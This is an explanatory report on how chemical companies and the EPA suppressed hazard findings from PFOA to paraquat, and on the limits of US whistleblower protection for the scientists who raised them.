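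Nakayama (2005), the EPA's head of enforcement, explained the gap in a memo to the agency's appeals board, *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*. He calculated that DuPont could be fined at most nearly $184 million for withholding the 1981 findings on pregnant workers, based on daily fines for almost twenty years. A judge might have cut this to $16.6 million by counting only the days in the five years before the EPA filed its complaint, or to $6.1 million by deciding that the omission did not directly disrupt the agency's work. The EPA might have won nothing for the hidden water tests, because its own 1990s programme to encourage late reporting had left the rules unclear. DuPont admitted no liability and said it had read the reporting rules differently.

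Residents won much more in court. Bilott filed a class action in 2001, after Joe Kiger, a local teacher, had spent months asking officials about his water (Type Investigations, 2015). DuPont settled with 70,000 people in 2004 for more than $300 million, according to New College of Florida's *Robert Bilott '83, Attorney Who Became 'DuPont's Worst Nightmare' Speaks*.

The settlement also paid for the research that DuPont never did. About 69,000 residents gave blood samples and medical histories, and three epidemiologists approved by both sides studied the health effects. By 2012 they had found a "probable link" between PFOA and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. Class members with these illnesses could then sue for damages, and more than 3,500 did. In 2017 DuPont and its spin-off Chemours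 agreed to pay $671 million to settle those cases, again without admitting fault.

### Glenn Evers and the popcorn bags

Glenn Evers, a chemical engineer who spent 22 years at DuPont, spoke out about food packaging in November 2005. DuPont made Zonyl RP, a grease-resistant coating for products such as popcorn bags and fast-food wrappers. When the company sought approval for it in the 1960s, FDA scientists wanted a two-year health study. Crunden and Whittenberg (2022) reported that DuPont instead halved the amount of coating it planned to use, and that its lawyer said the coating would get into food only in "exceptional circumstances".

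In 1987 DuPont scientists compared two possible new coatings with Zonyl RP, which released 0.62 parts per million of fluorochemicals when it was supposed to release no more than 0.2. Evers, a DuPont engineer, said he urged executives to notify the FDA and that they told him they were working on it, according to CorpWatch's *Engineer: DuPont hid facts about paper coating*. He lost his job in 2002.

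By the time he spoke publicly, Evers was suing DuPont and claimed it had fired him for objecting to its practices. That gave him a motive to attack the company, but internal documents that the advocacy group Environmental Working Group (2005) sent to the FDA contained the same figures. DuPont told ABC News (*Whistleblower Questions Safety of Food Packaging*, 2005) that he had left in a restructuring, that it had always complied with the FDA's rules and that its products were safe.

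The documents prove that the coating came off faster than expected, but not that the amount was harmful. The group's own toxicologist agreed that the treated paper contained no PFOA, and said that PFOA formed in the body after people swallowed the coating. The FDA was investigating, but said at the time that the packaging was still safe to use. In 2024 it announced that manufacturers had stopped selling PFAS greaseproofing for food packaging in the United States.

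### Other ways of controlling what scientists disclose

Wilhelm Hueper, a pathologist, joined DuPont's toxicology laboratory in 1934 to study bladder cancer among its dye workers. He showed that 2-naphthylamine, a chemical used to make dyes, caused bladder tumours in dogs. By his later account, DuPont barred him from the dye works after he complained that managers had cleaned it up for his visit. DuPont dismissed him in 1937, and he said the company forbade him to publish his research without permission.

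The ban did not hide the hazard completely. DuPont's medical director had already reported bladder tumours in dye workers in a medical journal in 1936, and Hueper's dog study appeared in 1938. Yet DuPont made the chemical until 1955. *Miscellaneous Chemical Carcinogens*, by Badger, described it as the most potent cause of occupational bladder tumours between 1915 and 1951, with tumours appearing an average of 16 years after exposure. Since the hazard was in print, better protection for Hueper might have changed little unless someone also had the power to stop production.

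In 1959, V.K. Rowe, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, wrote to his counterpart at a competitor, B.F. Goodrich, that exposure at the accepted workplace limit for vinyl chloride, used to make plastic, would cause "rather appreciable injury". Rowe asked him to keep this opinion in confidence. According to *Vinyl Chloride*, a case study of suppressed data, the public learned of the chemical's deadly effects only in 1974, after three workers at a Goodrich plant in Louisville had died.

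David Kern, an occupational physician at a Rhode Island hospital affiliated with Brown University, signed a confidentiality agreement in 1994 when he visited Microfibres, a local factory that coated fabric with tiny nylon fibres. Two years later the company asked him to investigate lung disease among its workers. When he prepared to present his results to other lung specialists, Microfibres objected that the agreement covered his findings and threatened to sue. The hospital and the university advised him to withdraw, but he gave the talk in May 1997. Soon afterwards they told him that his programme would close and he would lose his post, though they denied that this was punishment. Retaliation laws usually restrain a worker's own employer, but Microfibres was Kern's client.

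Jon Heylings, a toxicologist at the British chemical company ICI, objected internally and lost the argument. ICI made the weedkiller paraquat, which is often fatal if swallowed, and added a drug to make people vomit the poison before it could kill them. In 1990 Heylings warned colleagues that the dose of the drug was far too low and that the company had based it on a misleading analysis of the data. His memos became widely known in 2021, after lawsuits in the United States had exposed the company's files. Syngenta, which inherited the product, rejected his criticism. It said the right dose was a complex medical question, that more of the drug could itself cause harm, and that regulators had approved the level.

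### Comparing the cases

| Person | What they knew | Whom they told | What restrained them | Years until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hueper | A dye chemical caused bladder tumours in dogs | DuPont managers | Exclusion from the plant, dismissal, a ban on publishing | About 1 (1938) |
| Rowe | The vinyl chloride limit was unsafe | A competitor's toxicologist | Confidence between companies | 15 (1959 to 1974) |
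| Johnson | PFOS was in the public's blood | A few colleagues | Loyalty, fear of dismissal, work for company lawyers | More than 20 (late 1970s to 2000) |
| Evers | A food coating came off at three times the agreed rate | DuPont managers | Assurances that the company was dealing with it | 18 (1987 to 2005) |
| Heylings | The safety additive in paraquat was too weak | ICI colleagues | Managers overruled him | 31 (1990 to 2021) |
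| Kern | Nylon fibre workers had a new lung disease | The company, then other doctors | A confidentiality agreement and the loss of his post | About 1 (1996 to 1997) |
| Hansen | PFOS was in nearly everyone's blood | Managers and the chief executive | Reassurance, divided knowledge, reassignment | 3 (1997 to 2000), but 27 for her own account |
| Purdy | PFOS had spread through the food chain | Managers and the EPA | Delays and orders not to write things down | 3 (1999 to 2002) |

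Kern is the only person in the table whom a company is known to have threatened with a confidentiality agreement, and his finding was among the quickest to become public. The table includes only cases that eventually became public, so it cannot show how many people have stayed silent because of a contract. It does show that a company can keep a hazard secret for decades without threatening anyone.

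Much of the silence at 3M arose because knowledge of the hazard was divided among its scientists. Hansen knew that PFOS was in human blood but had not seen the animal studies. Johnson, who called himself a "loyal soldier", knew that it accumulated in the body but did not think it caused serious illness. A retaliation law might have helped Hansen challenge her reassignment, but it could not have given her the animal data. Without knowing that monkeys had died, she saw no danger to report.

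Taves and Guy did not work for 3M, so the company could not fire them. Company representatives visited Taves's laboratory and asked about everything he was doing, but 3M never confirmed that the chemical in the blood was its own. Guy had no money to research the question, and he became a dentist.

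## What happened to government scientists who said chemical risk assessments were altered?

On 28 June 2021, four EPA scientists told the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, that managers were making new chemicals seem safer than the evidence showed. They alleged that managers had removed hazards from the assessments after the EPA's own staff had found them, whereas 3M and DuPont had kept test results from the agency.

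PEER, the group that had publicised Richard Purdy's letter about 3M, filed the complaint for chemist Martin Phillips, toxicologist William Irwin, and their colleagues Sarah Gallagher and Elyse Osterweil. A fifth scientist filed a complaint in August.

### How a warning disappears from an assessment

A company needs the EPA's permission to sell a new chemical, and the agency has 90 days to decide. Until 2016 the EPA fully assessed about a fifth of the chemicals submitted. Congress then required a full assessment of every one, but the division that did the work got no extra staff. One manager described the pressure to clear the backlog as "pushing us like animals in a farm", according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024).

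Assessors often have little or no test data on a new chemical, so they infer its hazards from an analogue, a similar chemical that someone has already tested. They take a "point of departure" from the analogue's studies, usually the lowest dose that visibly harmed the animals. The lower that dose, the more dangerous the new chemical looks. The division had no written guidance on choosing analogues, so a manager could remove a hazard from an assessment by switching to a different analogue, without falsifying any data.

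In one dispute, an assessor had concluded that a new chemical could harm reproduction. The assessor had rejected a comparison with a similar chemical that seemed safer, because researchers had fed that chemical to animals in peanut oil. Both the oil and the similar chemical were esters, which the same enzymes break down, so the oil might have occupied those enzymes and hidden some of the chemical's toxicity. The company objected, and in August 2020 the office's senior science adviser told it that the EPA would drop the warning. This may have been an honest scientific disagreement, and in the retaliation reports the inspector general did not decide who was right.

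Some other allegations are harder to explain that way. Phillips told The Intercept (2021) that he had found that exposure to one chemical was more than 15,000 times the safe dose. Three months later he noticed a new assessment in the EPA's computer system that described the risk as slight if workers wore protective gear. ProPublica reported that someone deleted an assessment in which Phillips had noted miscarriages and birth defects in rats, and replaced it with one that left them out. After he asked for the original back, managers moved him out of the division. Osterweil said managers pressed her to remove information from animal studies, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Officials Interfered with Chemical Safety Studies*. The complaint also alleged that managers gave assessments to inexperienced employees who would not object.

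Managers replied that the scientists were too cautious and too slow, and that some of the companies' criticisms were valid. One wrote that the scientists were "trying to indict every chemical". Disagreements did take time, but all the assessors ran late, and companies caused much of the delay by sending new material that the EPA had to consider. An assessment that listed fewer hazards gave a company less to dispute, so it went through faster. The deadline therefore gave managers a reason to prefer the milder assessment, even if they did not want to favour a company.

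The scientists soon lost their anonymity inside the agency. PEER had sent the complaint, with their names, to Michal Freedhoff, the assistant administrator in charge of chemical safety, who forwarded it to senior managers. The next day an official sent it to everyone it mentioned. She noted in her email that the four were entitled to whistleblower protection, but did not remove their names. Two days later the employees named in the complaint met to discuss it, The Intercept reported.

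### What the inspector general upheld

In September 2024, more than three years after the first complaint, EPA Inspector General Sean O'Donnell released a separate report on each scientist's claims of retaliation. His office upheld claims by three of the five. The public versions conceal the names, but Phillips, Gallagher and Irwin confirmed to ProPublica that they were the three.

| Report | Retaliation upheld | Retaliation not upheld |
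|---|---|---|
| 24-N-0061 | Lower rating on part of an appraisal; reassignment | Rejection for a temporary post |
| 24-N-0062 | None | Two appraisals, refused leave, rejection for a temporary post, two actions concealed in the public version |
| 24-N-0063 | Lower appraisal; withheld cash or time-off award | Rejection for another post |
| 24-N-0064 | None | Withheld promotion |
| 24-N-0065 | Lower appraisal | Reassignment |

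For each claim, investigators first asked whether the scientist's disagreement or complaint was a contributing factor in the penalty. That test was met if a manager knew of the disagreement or complaint and imposed the penalty within about two years. The EPA then had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same penalty anyway. Investigators looked at the agency's stated reasons, any sign of hostility, and how it had treated similar employees who had not spoken up.

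Managers' statements weakened the EPA's case. One supervisor had written in an appraisal that "differences of opinion" had delayed the work. In another case, a scientist warned that a proposed change would not protect against harm to the fetus, and others at a meeting agreed. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that the senior science adviser still suggested letting the scientist write up the assessment to "build the record" of poor performance. But the agency won where it had good independent reasons for its actions. PEER's *EPA Scientists Punished for Identifying Chemical Risks* (2024) lists being passed over for new posts as retaliation, but the inspector general did not uphold any of the claims about new posts.

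All three scientists who won did so under the EPA's Scientific Integrity Policy, an internal rule that protects employees who express a differing scientific opinion. Only one also won under the Whistleblower Protection Act. When an inspector general finds that a supervisor broke the Act, the agency head must propose suspending that supervisor for at least three days. The policy does not specify whether the same penalty applies for violating it.

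O'Donnell otherwise recommended only that the EPA take or consider "appropriate corrective action". Freedhoff announced refresher training for managers and said her office was reviewing the reports. The EPA does not seem to have announced any suspensions. It had already created two internal science advisory councils, and three of the officials named in the complaints had left. The agency blamed pressure from the first Trump administration and said the workplace had since changed. O'Donnell answered that "more work is needed", according to PEER. Gallagher told ProPublica that the scientists still had no assurance that anyone would fix the problems with the assessments.

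### How the law protects federal employees

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 strengthened a system Congress had created in 1978. A federal employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates and can ask the agency to undo the penalty. If the agency refuses, the office can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), a three-member panel that hears federal employees' appeals. If the office drops the complaint or has not resolved it after 120 days, the employee can take it to the board without the office. Most permanent employees can also appeal a dismissal, a demotion or a suspension of more than 14 days directly to the board. The loser can usually appeal to a federal court.

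Unlike many laws for private employees, the Act can protect a disclosure to a newspaper, unless a statute specifically forbids it or the information is classified. But the employee must have evidence of a type of wrongdoing or danger that the Act lists. A scientist who merely thinks a manager chose the wrong analogue may need to rely on the EPA's policy. Since 2012 the Act has also covered reports of censored research, if the employee reasonably believes the censorship breaks the law or would cause one of the listed harms.

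One of those harms is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, a standard that bills to protect AI employees have borrowed. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told the Washington Post that staff shortages were putting visitors and motorists at risk. The Interior Department fired her in 2004. The appeals court that heard her case said that, in deciding whether a danger met the standard, the board should consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The board ordered her reinstatement in January 2011.

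Some of the changes to the chemical assessments could meet that test. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that managers revised one scientist's assessment in May 2020, and that the revision removed the reproductive toxicity concern from the chemical's safety data sheet. Workers who handle a chemical rely on that sheet, so the harm could be serious and happen fairly soon. The likelihood of harm would be harder to prove if the warning was based on data on a similar chemical rather than tests of the chemical itself.

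### William Marcus and the fluoride memo

William Marcus, a toxicologist and senior science adviser in the EPA's drinking water office, had won a similar dispute in the 1990s. A government study had found bone cancers in some male rats that drank fluoridated water, and reviewers called the evidence that fluoride caused cancer "equivocal". In a May 1990 memo, Marcus argued that the reviewers had downgraded some of the tumours, and he asked for an independent review. The memo reached the press, and the EPA fired him in 1992, accusing him of misconduct that included improper outside work as an expert witness.

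Marcus filed his claim with the Labor Department under the environmental statutes instead of going to the MSPB. A judge there found that the EPA had fired him for opposing its position on fluoride and that its stated reasons were a pretext. In February 1994, nearly two years after Marcus lost his job, the Labor Secretary ordered the EPA to reinstate him with back pay and $50,000 in damages.

Marcus did not need to be right about fluoride, because the law protects a reasonable belief. The ruling did not show that he was, and in 2006 the National Research Council still described the evidence on bone cancer as tentative and mixed.

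### The declaration of dissent

On 30 June 2025, EPA staff published the "Declaration of Dissent", an open letter to Administrator Lee Zeldin. It accused the second Trump administration of "recklessly undermining" the agency's mission. About 270 current and former employees signed it, according to Senator Van Hollen's office (2026), and PEER estimates that about 160 employees signed publicly. On 3 July the EPA put 144 signers on leave and began investigating them. Its press office cited a "zero-tolerance policy" for officials who unlawfully undermined the administration's agenda, as quoted in MS NOW's *EPA scrambles to punish staffers who signed onto anti-Trump ‘dissent’ statement*.

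An EPA employment lawyer had written an email about the signers the day before. E&E News obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act. PEER's *Blockbuster New Documents Show EPA Employees Should Never Have Been Fired* (2026) describes it as part of an explicit warning against retaliation. PEER represents some of the dismissed employees, so it has an interest in reading the emails that way.

By the end of 2025 the EPA had dismissed about 15 employees who signed a dissent letter, seven of them in their probationary first year. The agency said it chose people in "public-facing" roles, according to Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025). Many other signers faced suspension. Employees at NASA and the National Science Foundation who signed similar letters faced no discipline, PEER reported in May 2026, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency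 reinstated more than a dozen after eight months on paid leave. The other agencies' decisions make it harder for the EPA to argue that it had to fire people to function properly.

The signers have taken their cases to different places, partly because their legal rights differ:

- Six dismissed employees appealed to the MSPB in late 2025.
- Fifteen suspended employees complained to the Office of Special Counsel in April 2026, as Mehta (2026), in *EPA Staff Challenge Suspensions Over Critical Open Letter*, reported.
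- Seven former employees went to federal court on 30 June 2026, according to SEJ's *Seven Former EPA Workers File Lawsuits Alleging Unjust Firings* (2026). They say the EPA picked them because they had fewer civil service protections, Wagner (2026), in *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*, reported.
- Their union sued in September, alleging that the EPA had ended its labour contract partly to make it easier to discipline signers, according to Wagner (2026), in *EPA union sues management over contract termination*.

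As of early October 2026, neither the board nor a court appears to have ruled on whether the punishments were lawful. The Whistleblower Protection Act may not cover much of the letter, because it protects disagreement with a lawful policy only if the employee reasonably believes that the policy involves one of the wrongs or dangers listed in the Act. This helps explain why the dismissed employees rely on the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has held that the amendment protects government employees who speak as private citizens on matters of public concern, unless the harm to the agency's work outweighs their interest in speaking. The signers said they were writing as private citizens. A chemical assessor who objects to a manager's edits, however, is doing official work, which the First Amendment does not protect from discipline.

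### When the protectors lose their members or their independence

The Merit Systems Protection Board needs two members to decide a case. It had too few from January 2017 to March 2022, so it could not have ruled on an appeal when the chemical scientists first complained, and it built up a backlog of about 3,800 cases. The board's administrative judges kept issuing initial decisions, but an agency that lost could petition the board, where the case would wait.

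In early 2025, President Trump removed several of the officials who enforce these protections. He fired O'Donnell in January, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. In September a federal judge ruled that he had unlawfully fired eight of the others, but she did not reinstate them.

In February Trump fired the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, Cathy Harris. A court briefly reinstated Dellinger, and he persuaded the board to suspend the dismissals of nearly 6,000 probationary employees at the Agriculture Department. An appeals court then allowed Trump to remove him. Within weeks the Office of Special Counsel, under his replacement, dropped its inquiries into the mass dismissals of probationary employees, although the statute had not changed.

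The board lost its quorum again in April 2025 and regained it in October, before the six EPA employees appealed. On 29 June 2026, however, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will. The next day it refused to hear a case from a dismissed MSPB member (Jarvis, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). The president can now dismiss the board members who will judge his officials' punishment of the signers.

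The board may still rule for them, but lawyers for federal employees say it has already weakened the job protection of in-house judges across the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges’ Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* (2026). A federal court can correct the board's legal mistakes, though it normally defers to the board's findings of fact, such as why a manager acted.

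Marcus and the three chemical scientists won their cases after a new president had taken office. Marcus was dismissed under George H. W. Bush, and Bill Clinton's Labor Secretary ordered his reinstatement. O'Donnell reported under Joe Biden on acts that had mostly occurred under Donald Trump. Four people are too few to prove a pattern, but an administration can admit its predecessor's retaliation more easily than its own.

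### What each kind of insider can reveal

Government scientists see submissions from many companies, so they can notice that managers keep deleting the same kind of hazard from assessments. An employee of one manufacturer would see only the assessments of that company's chemicals, and might welcome a milder one. Government employees can also point to records that outsiders can request under the Freedom of Information Act, as E&E News did, while a company's internal emails usually stay private unless a court or regulator demands them.

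The main restriction on these scientists is the Toxic Substances Control Act, which makes it a crime for EPA employees to knowingly disclose a company's confidential business information. That information can include a new chemical's identity. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect disclosures to the press that a statute specifically forbids. A scientist may therefore be free to tell the public that the EPA deleted a birth defect warning, but not which chemical the warning concerned. Inspectors general and Congress can receive those details.

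Company scientists know about tests that nobody has sent to the government. 3M, for example, left animal studies out of its 1998 report on PFOS. EPA employees could not have revealed those studies if the agency had never received them. A 3M employee who revealed them would have lacked the general protection that federal employees have for warning of a danger.

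## What do the employee protection clauses in environmental law give a worker?

Unlike federal employees, private employees have no general right to warn of a danger to public health. But a company chemist who warns about polluted air or water, waste, or an industrial chemical may be able to bring a claim under one of six environmental laws. Congress put an employee protection clause in each of them between 1972 and 1980, and the Labor Department decides the claims.

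All six clauses give the worker 30 days to complain. The worker must then show that the disclosure was a motivating factor in the employer's decision, meaning one reason for it but not necessarily the only one.

| Law and year of its clause | Employers covered | What the text protects | Remedies in the statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act, 1972 | Private, state and local | Starting a proceeding under the Act, or testifying in one | Reinstatement with compensation |
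| Safe Drinking Water Act, 1974 | Private, federal, state and local | Starting, assisting or testifying in a proceeding, or any other action to carry out the Act's purposes | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory and punitive damages |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 23, 1976 | Private, state and local | Starting, assisting or testifying in a proceeding, or any other action to carry out the Act's purposes | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory and punitive damages |
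| Solid Waste Disposal Act, 1976 | Private, federal, state and local | Starting a proceeding under the Act, or testifying in one | Reinstatement with compensation |
| Clean Air Act, 1977 | Private, federal, state and local | Starting, assisting or testifying in a proceeding, or any other action to carry out the Act's purposes | Reinstatement, back pay, and compensatory damages if the Labor Secretary chooses |
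| Superfund law, 1980 | Private, federal, state and local | Giving information to a state or the federal government, starting a proceeding, or testifying | Reinstatement with compensation |

Workers who win can recover their legal costs under all six clauses. The Labor Department's regulations also allow compensatory damages under every clause, including those that do not mention such damages. The Toxic Substances Control Act does not bind federal employers, so the EPA scientists who said managers had altered their chemical assessments could not use its clause, even though they were helping to carry out the Act.

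### From complaint to court

eCFR's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Employee Protection Provisions*, the government's online text of the regulations, sets out how a claim proceeds. The rules form Part 24 of Title 29.

1. The worker complains to OSHA by phone, in writing or in person, in any language. The 30 days begin once the employer has made the decision and told the worker about it.
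2. OSHA checks whether the worker has alleged a protected disclosure, an employer who knew or suspected it, a penalty, and some reason to connect them. A dismissal soon after the disclosure can be reason enough. The employer gets 20 days to respond. OSHA should issue its findings within 30 days of the complaint, and it can order the employer to reinstate the worker.
3. Either side then has 30 days to object. If one does, an administrative law judge at the Labor Department hears the whole case afresh, and each side can demand documents from the other. OSHA does not usually take part, so the worker needs a lawyer or must argue the case alone.
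4. The loser has ten business days to petition the Administrative Review Board, a panel within the department that may decline the case. The Labor Secretary can review the board's decisions.
5. The loser can then go to a federal court of appeals. The time limit is 60 days under the clean air, drinking water and toxic substances laws, 90 under the solid waste law and 120 under the Clean Water Act. Superfund cases go to a federal district court instead.

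The board is supposed to issue its final decision within 90 days of the original complaint, but this is hardly possible if the case is contested. OSHA's 30 days, the 30 days for objections, the ten business days for a petition and the board's 30 days to accept it already add up to about 104 days, without any time for a hearing.

An objection also suspends OSHA's order, so a company told to reinstate a worker can keep the worker out by objecting. The worker may run out of money before the judge rules. Even if the Labor Department is slow, the worker cannot take the claim to a federal trial court. The Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act allow a lawsuit to make the department perform a duty, but winning one would only force the department to decide the claim.

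A worker who proves at the hearing that the disclosure was a motivating factor in the penalty still loses if the employer shows that it would more likely than not have imposed the same penalty without it. A company that was already cutting jobs can often make a plausible case that it would have.

The worker may prefer to settle. The department must approve settlements under the clean air, drinking water and toxic substances laws, so it can refuse terms that would stop the worker from talking to regulators. The other three laws do not require approval.

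### A toxicologist misses the deadline

Suppose a toxicologist at a chemical company finds that a solvent causes birth defects in rats. On 2 March 2026 she sends her manager a memo saying that the company must report the result to the EPA under the Toxic Substances Control Act. On 16 March her manager tells her that her job will end on 30 April. The company offers her severance pay and gives her three weeks to consider it.

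Her deadline is 15 April, while she is still working for the company. She spends most of the month negotiating severance and does not want to spoil the talks by accusing the company of retaliation. On 4 May, the Monday after she leaves, she sees an employment lawyer, who tells her that she missed the deadline by 19 days.

OSHA can extend the time only in limited circumstances. Part 24 does not require her company to post a notice of these rights, so she may never have heard of them. Employers under the Energy Reorganization Act, which covers nuclear workers and gives them 180 days to file a complaint, must post one. A nuclear worker dismissed on the same day would have had until 12 September, and possibly longer if the employer had not posted the notice.

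If the toxicologist had complained on 10 April, the department's final decision would have been due on 9 July. Suppose OSHA ordered her reinstatement and the company received the order on 11 May. The company could wait until 10 June to object, leaving 29 days for the hearing, the judge's decision and any review by the board, while she remained out of work.

A short filing deadline can help because the claim starts while memories are fresh and perhaps before the employer has filled the job. Congress probably had this in mind when it told the Labor Department to investigate complaints under several of the clauses within 30 days. But a worker who misses the filing deadline usually loses the claim, while the rules don't penalize the department for missing its own deadline.

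In 1986, Congress added a section on asbestos in schools to the Toxic Substances Control Act. That section's employee protection clause gives workers a longer period, 90 days. According to the text reproduced by PEER (2014), the clause also covers information given to "any other person", which is much broader than the wording of the six older clauses.

### Does a memo to the boss count?

Even if the toxicologist files on time, the company can argue that her memo was not a protected disclosure because she sent it only to her manager. None of the six clauses expressly mentions reports to an employer, and two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether similar wording covers them.

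The earlier case came from the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas. Charles Atchison inspected welds there for Brown & Root, an engineering contractor unrelated to the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. His job included reporting work that did not meet the contract's specifications. In March 1982 he reported defects in welds that another inspector was supposed to check, and a later inspection confirmed some of them. In April a manager wrote that Atchison "refuses to limit his scope of responsibility", and the company fired him.

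The Labor Department's judge found that Atchison had lied on his job application and that she could not believe anything he said without other evidence. She still ruled for him, because the company had fired him for reports he filed in good faith and had invented other reasons for firing him. The Labor Secretary agreed, but refused to reinstate him because he had falsified his qualifications.

The appeals court set the award aside in December 1984. In *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan*, Jolly (1984) reasoned that an internal quality-control report was neither a "proceeding" nor "any other action to carry out the purposes" of the nuclear law. He read the clause as protecting people who report a company's failings to responsible officials. The case concerned the Energy Reorganization Act, but the drinking water, toxic substances and clean air clauses use almost the same words.

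In 1993 another appeals court considered the Clean Water Act's employee protection clause in *Passaic Valley Sewerage Commissioners v. Department of Labor*. Joseph Guttman worked for a public sewage authority in New Jersey. He complained to his superiors that its system for charging industrial users did not meet the Act's requirements, and the authority fired him. Judge Mansmann upheld the Labor Secretary's view that the clause protected his complaints. She thought the clause would achieve little if it protected employees only once they went to an outside agency. Employees normally go to their managers first, which gives the employer a chance to fix the problem without an investigation or a lawsuit.

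This was a harder case for the worker than Atchison's because the Clean Water Act lacks the phrase about any other action to carry out the law's purposes. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Federal Water Pollution Control Act* reproduces a 1972 congressional report that describes the Senate's version as protecting employees who had "testified or brought suit". Jolly therefore had the better argument about the wording. His view also has a practical argument behind it, because an inspector who files reports every day could turn almost any dismissal into a federal case.

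Mansmann's reading fits the purpose of the laws much better. Jolly's protects a worker who goes straight to the government but not one who gives the company a chance to correct a danger. Few employers would want to encourage workers to go to the government first. Internal reports are also the only kind that many scientists make. Kris Hansen, for example, told her managers at 3M what she had found in human blood, but did not contact the EPA.

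In 1992, Congress expressly protected nuclear workers who report concerns to their employer. It did not amend the six environmental clauses, so their protection for internal reports depends on the Labor Secretary's interpretation, which is now written into Part 24. In 2024, the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges need not defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. A company could therefore challenge the Secretary's interpretation again, and would probably have its best chance in the Fifth Circuit, where Jolly sat. That court covers Texas and Louisiana, which have many of the country's chemical plants. For now, the toxicologist would be safer if she also sent her findings to the EPA.

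### Which dangers does each law cover?

A worker's concern must also "touch on" public health or the environment in a way that one of the six statutes addresses, according to OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Whistleblower Protection Provisions of Six Environmental Statutes* (2021), a guide for the agency's staff. A complaint about a purely occupational danger does not qualify. If fumes sicken workers inside a plant and may also escape outdoors, a complaint about them can come under both the Clean Air Act and the Occupational Safety and Health Act.

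The guide gives the example of a janitor who sees rusty containers of paint near a boat launch that sometimes floods. He reports them to his supervisor and takes photographs to send to the EPA. Three of the six laws might protect him, and he does not need to know which one applies. OSHA asks what a reasonable person with the same training and experience would have believed, so it expects more from a specialist. The warning must also be specific enough for someone to investigate.

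A complaint based on a mistaken belief can be protected only while the belief is reasonable, and an employer's reassurance can make it unreasonable. In another of OSHA's examples, a teacher complains about possible lead in his school's water. The principal tells him that the water has passed its tests, but the teacher then warns parents and the media. OSHA treats his first complaint as potentially protected, but not the later ones.

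That is fair if the tests were sound, but less so if the employer is hiding the evidence, as some companies in this history did. If Hansen had objected to PFOS, 3M could have argued that its medical director had already answered her concern. The guide's section on refusals to work includes a partial safeguard, which is that the explanation must be one a reasonable person would find adequate.

A warning is easier to protect when it reaches the government. Richard Purdy's 1999 email to the EPA about PFOS would almost certainly have qualified for protection under the Toxic Substances Control Act, because he accused 3M of telling the agency too little. A Labor Department judge considered a similar report by Bhat, a water quality manager who told the EPA about high levels of lead in Washington's drinking water. FEDweek reported that her disclosures led to her removal. According to the judge's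 decision, the water authority had largely ignored her pleas to change its treatment process.

Under OSHA's guide, company scientists also benefit because the protections cover employees whose job is to find environmental problems and may cover reports to the news media.

### What Congress changed in later laws

Congress designed the whistleblower clauses for shareholder fraud (2002), consumer products (2008) and food (2011) differently from those in environmental law. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2023) collects the texts.

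| Feature | Six environmental laws | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, 2008, and Food Safety Modernization Act, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complain | 30 days | 90 days, raised to 180 in 2010 | 180 days |
| What the worker must prove | Motivating factor | Contributing factor | Contributing factor |
| How firmly the employer must prove it would have acted anyway | More likely than not | Clear and convincing evidence | Clear and convincing evidence |
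| OSHA's reinstatement order during an appeal | Suspended by an objection | Stays in force | Stays in force |
| Federal trial court if the department is slow | No | After 180 days | After 210 days |
| Reports to the employer | Protected by interpretation | Protected in the text | Protected in the text |

The change in the burden of proof could decide a close case. Suppose a judge concludes that the toxicologist's memo contributed to her dismissal, but thinks it 60 per cent likely that she would have lost her job to budget cuts anyway. She would lose under the Toxic Substances Control Act but win under the later laws, because 60 per cent is well short of clear and convincing evidence. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court clarified the worker's burden, holding that a worker suing under Sarbanes-Oxley need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

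The right to move a case from the Labor Department to federal court matters even to workers who never use it, because a company has less reason to stall if the worker can go there and ask for a jury. The reinstatement rule should also limit delay, since an employer can no longer postpone OSHA's order just by filing an objection. A court may still have to enforce the order, though, and judges have disagreed about whether they can do so before it is final.

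One advantage of the older laws is that the drinking water and toxic substances clauses allow punitive damages, which none of the three later statutes does. The later laws also do little for someone who finds a serious hazard that no rule forbids.

Congress gave the same improvements to nuclear workers, who have the contributing-factor test and the right to go to court after a year, as well as their longer deadline. But in June 2026, Part 24 still applied the old rules to workers under the environmental laws.

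### The gap for tobacco employees

None of these laws would have clearly protected a tobacco company's research chief in 1993. The U.S. Code's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (2015) seems the closest fit for Jeffrey Wigand's complaint about the flavouring coumarin, but its definition of a chemical substance excludes tobacco and tobacco products. The Clean Air Act deals with outdoor air, not the smoke a person inhales from a cigarette. Wigand was worried about customers, not workers, so the Occupational Safety and Health Act did not fit either. The FDA did not yet regulate cigarettes, and the law it enforced had no employee protection clause.

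A lawyer might have argued that coumarin was an industrial chemical before the company put it in pipe tobacco. Even if that argument had succeeded, Wigand would have had to complain within 30 days of his dismissal on 24 March 1993, while he was still relying on his severance pay. Kentucky's exception to at-will employment would probably not have helped, because its courts required a public policy found in the state's constitution or statutes.

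Wigand's case did not lead to a law protecting tobacco employees, although the 1999 film *The Insider* made him one of the best-known whistleblowers in the United States. The 1997 agreement that freed him from the industry's lawsuits gave no rights to later employees who spoke out.

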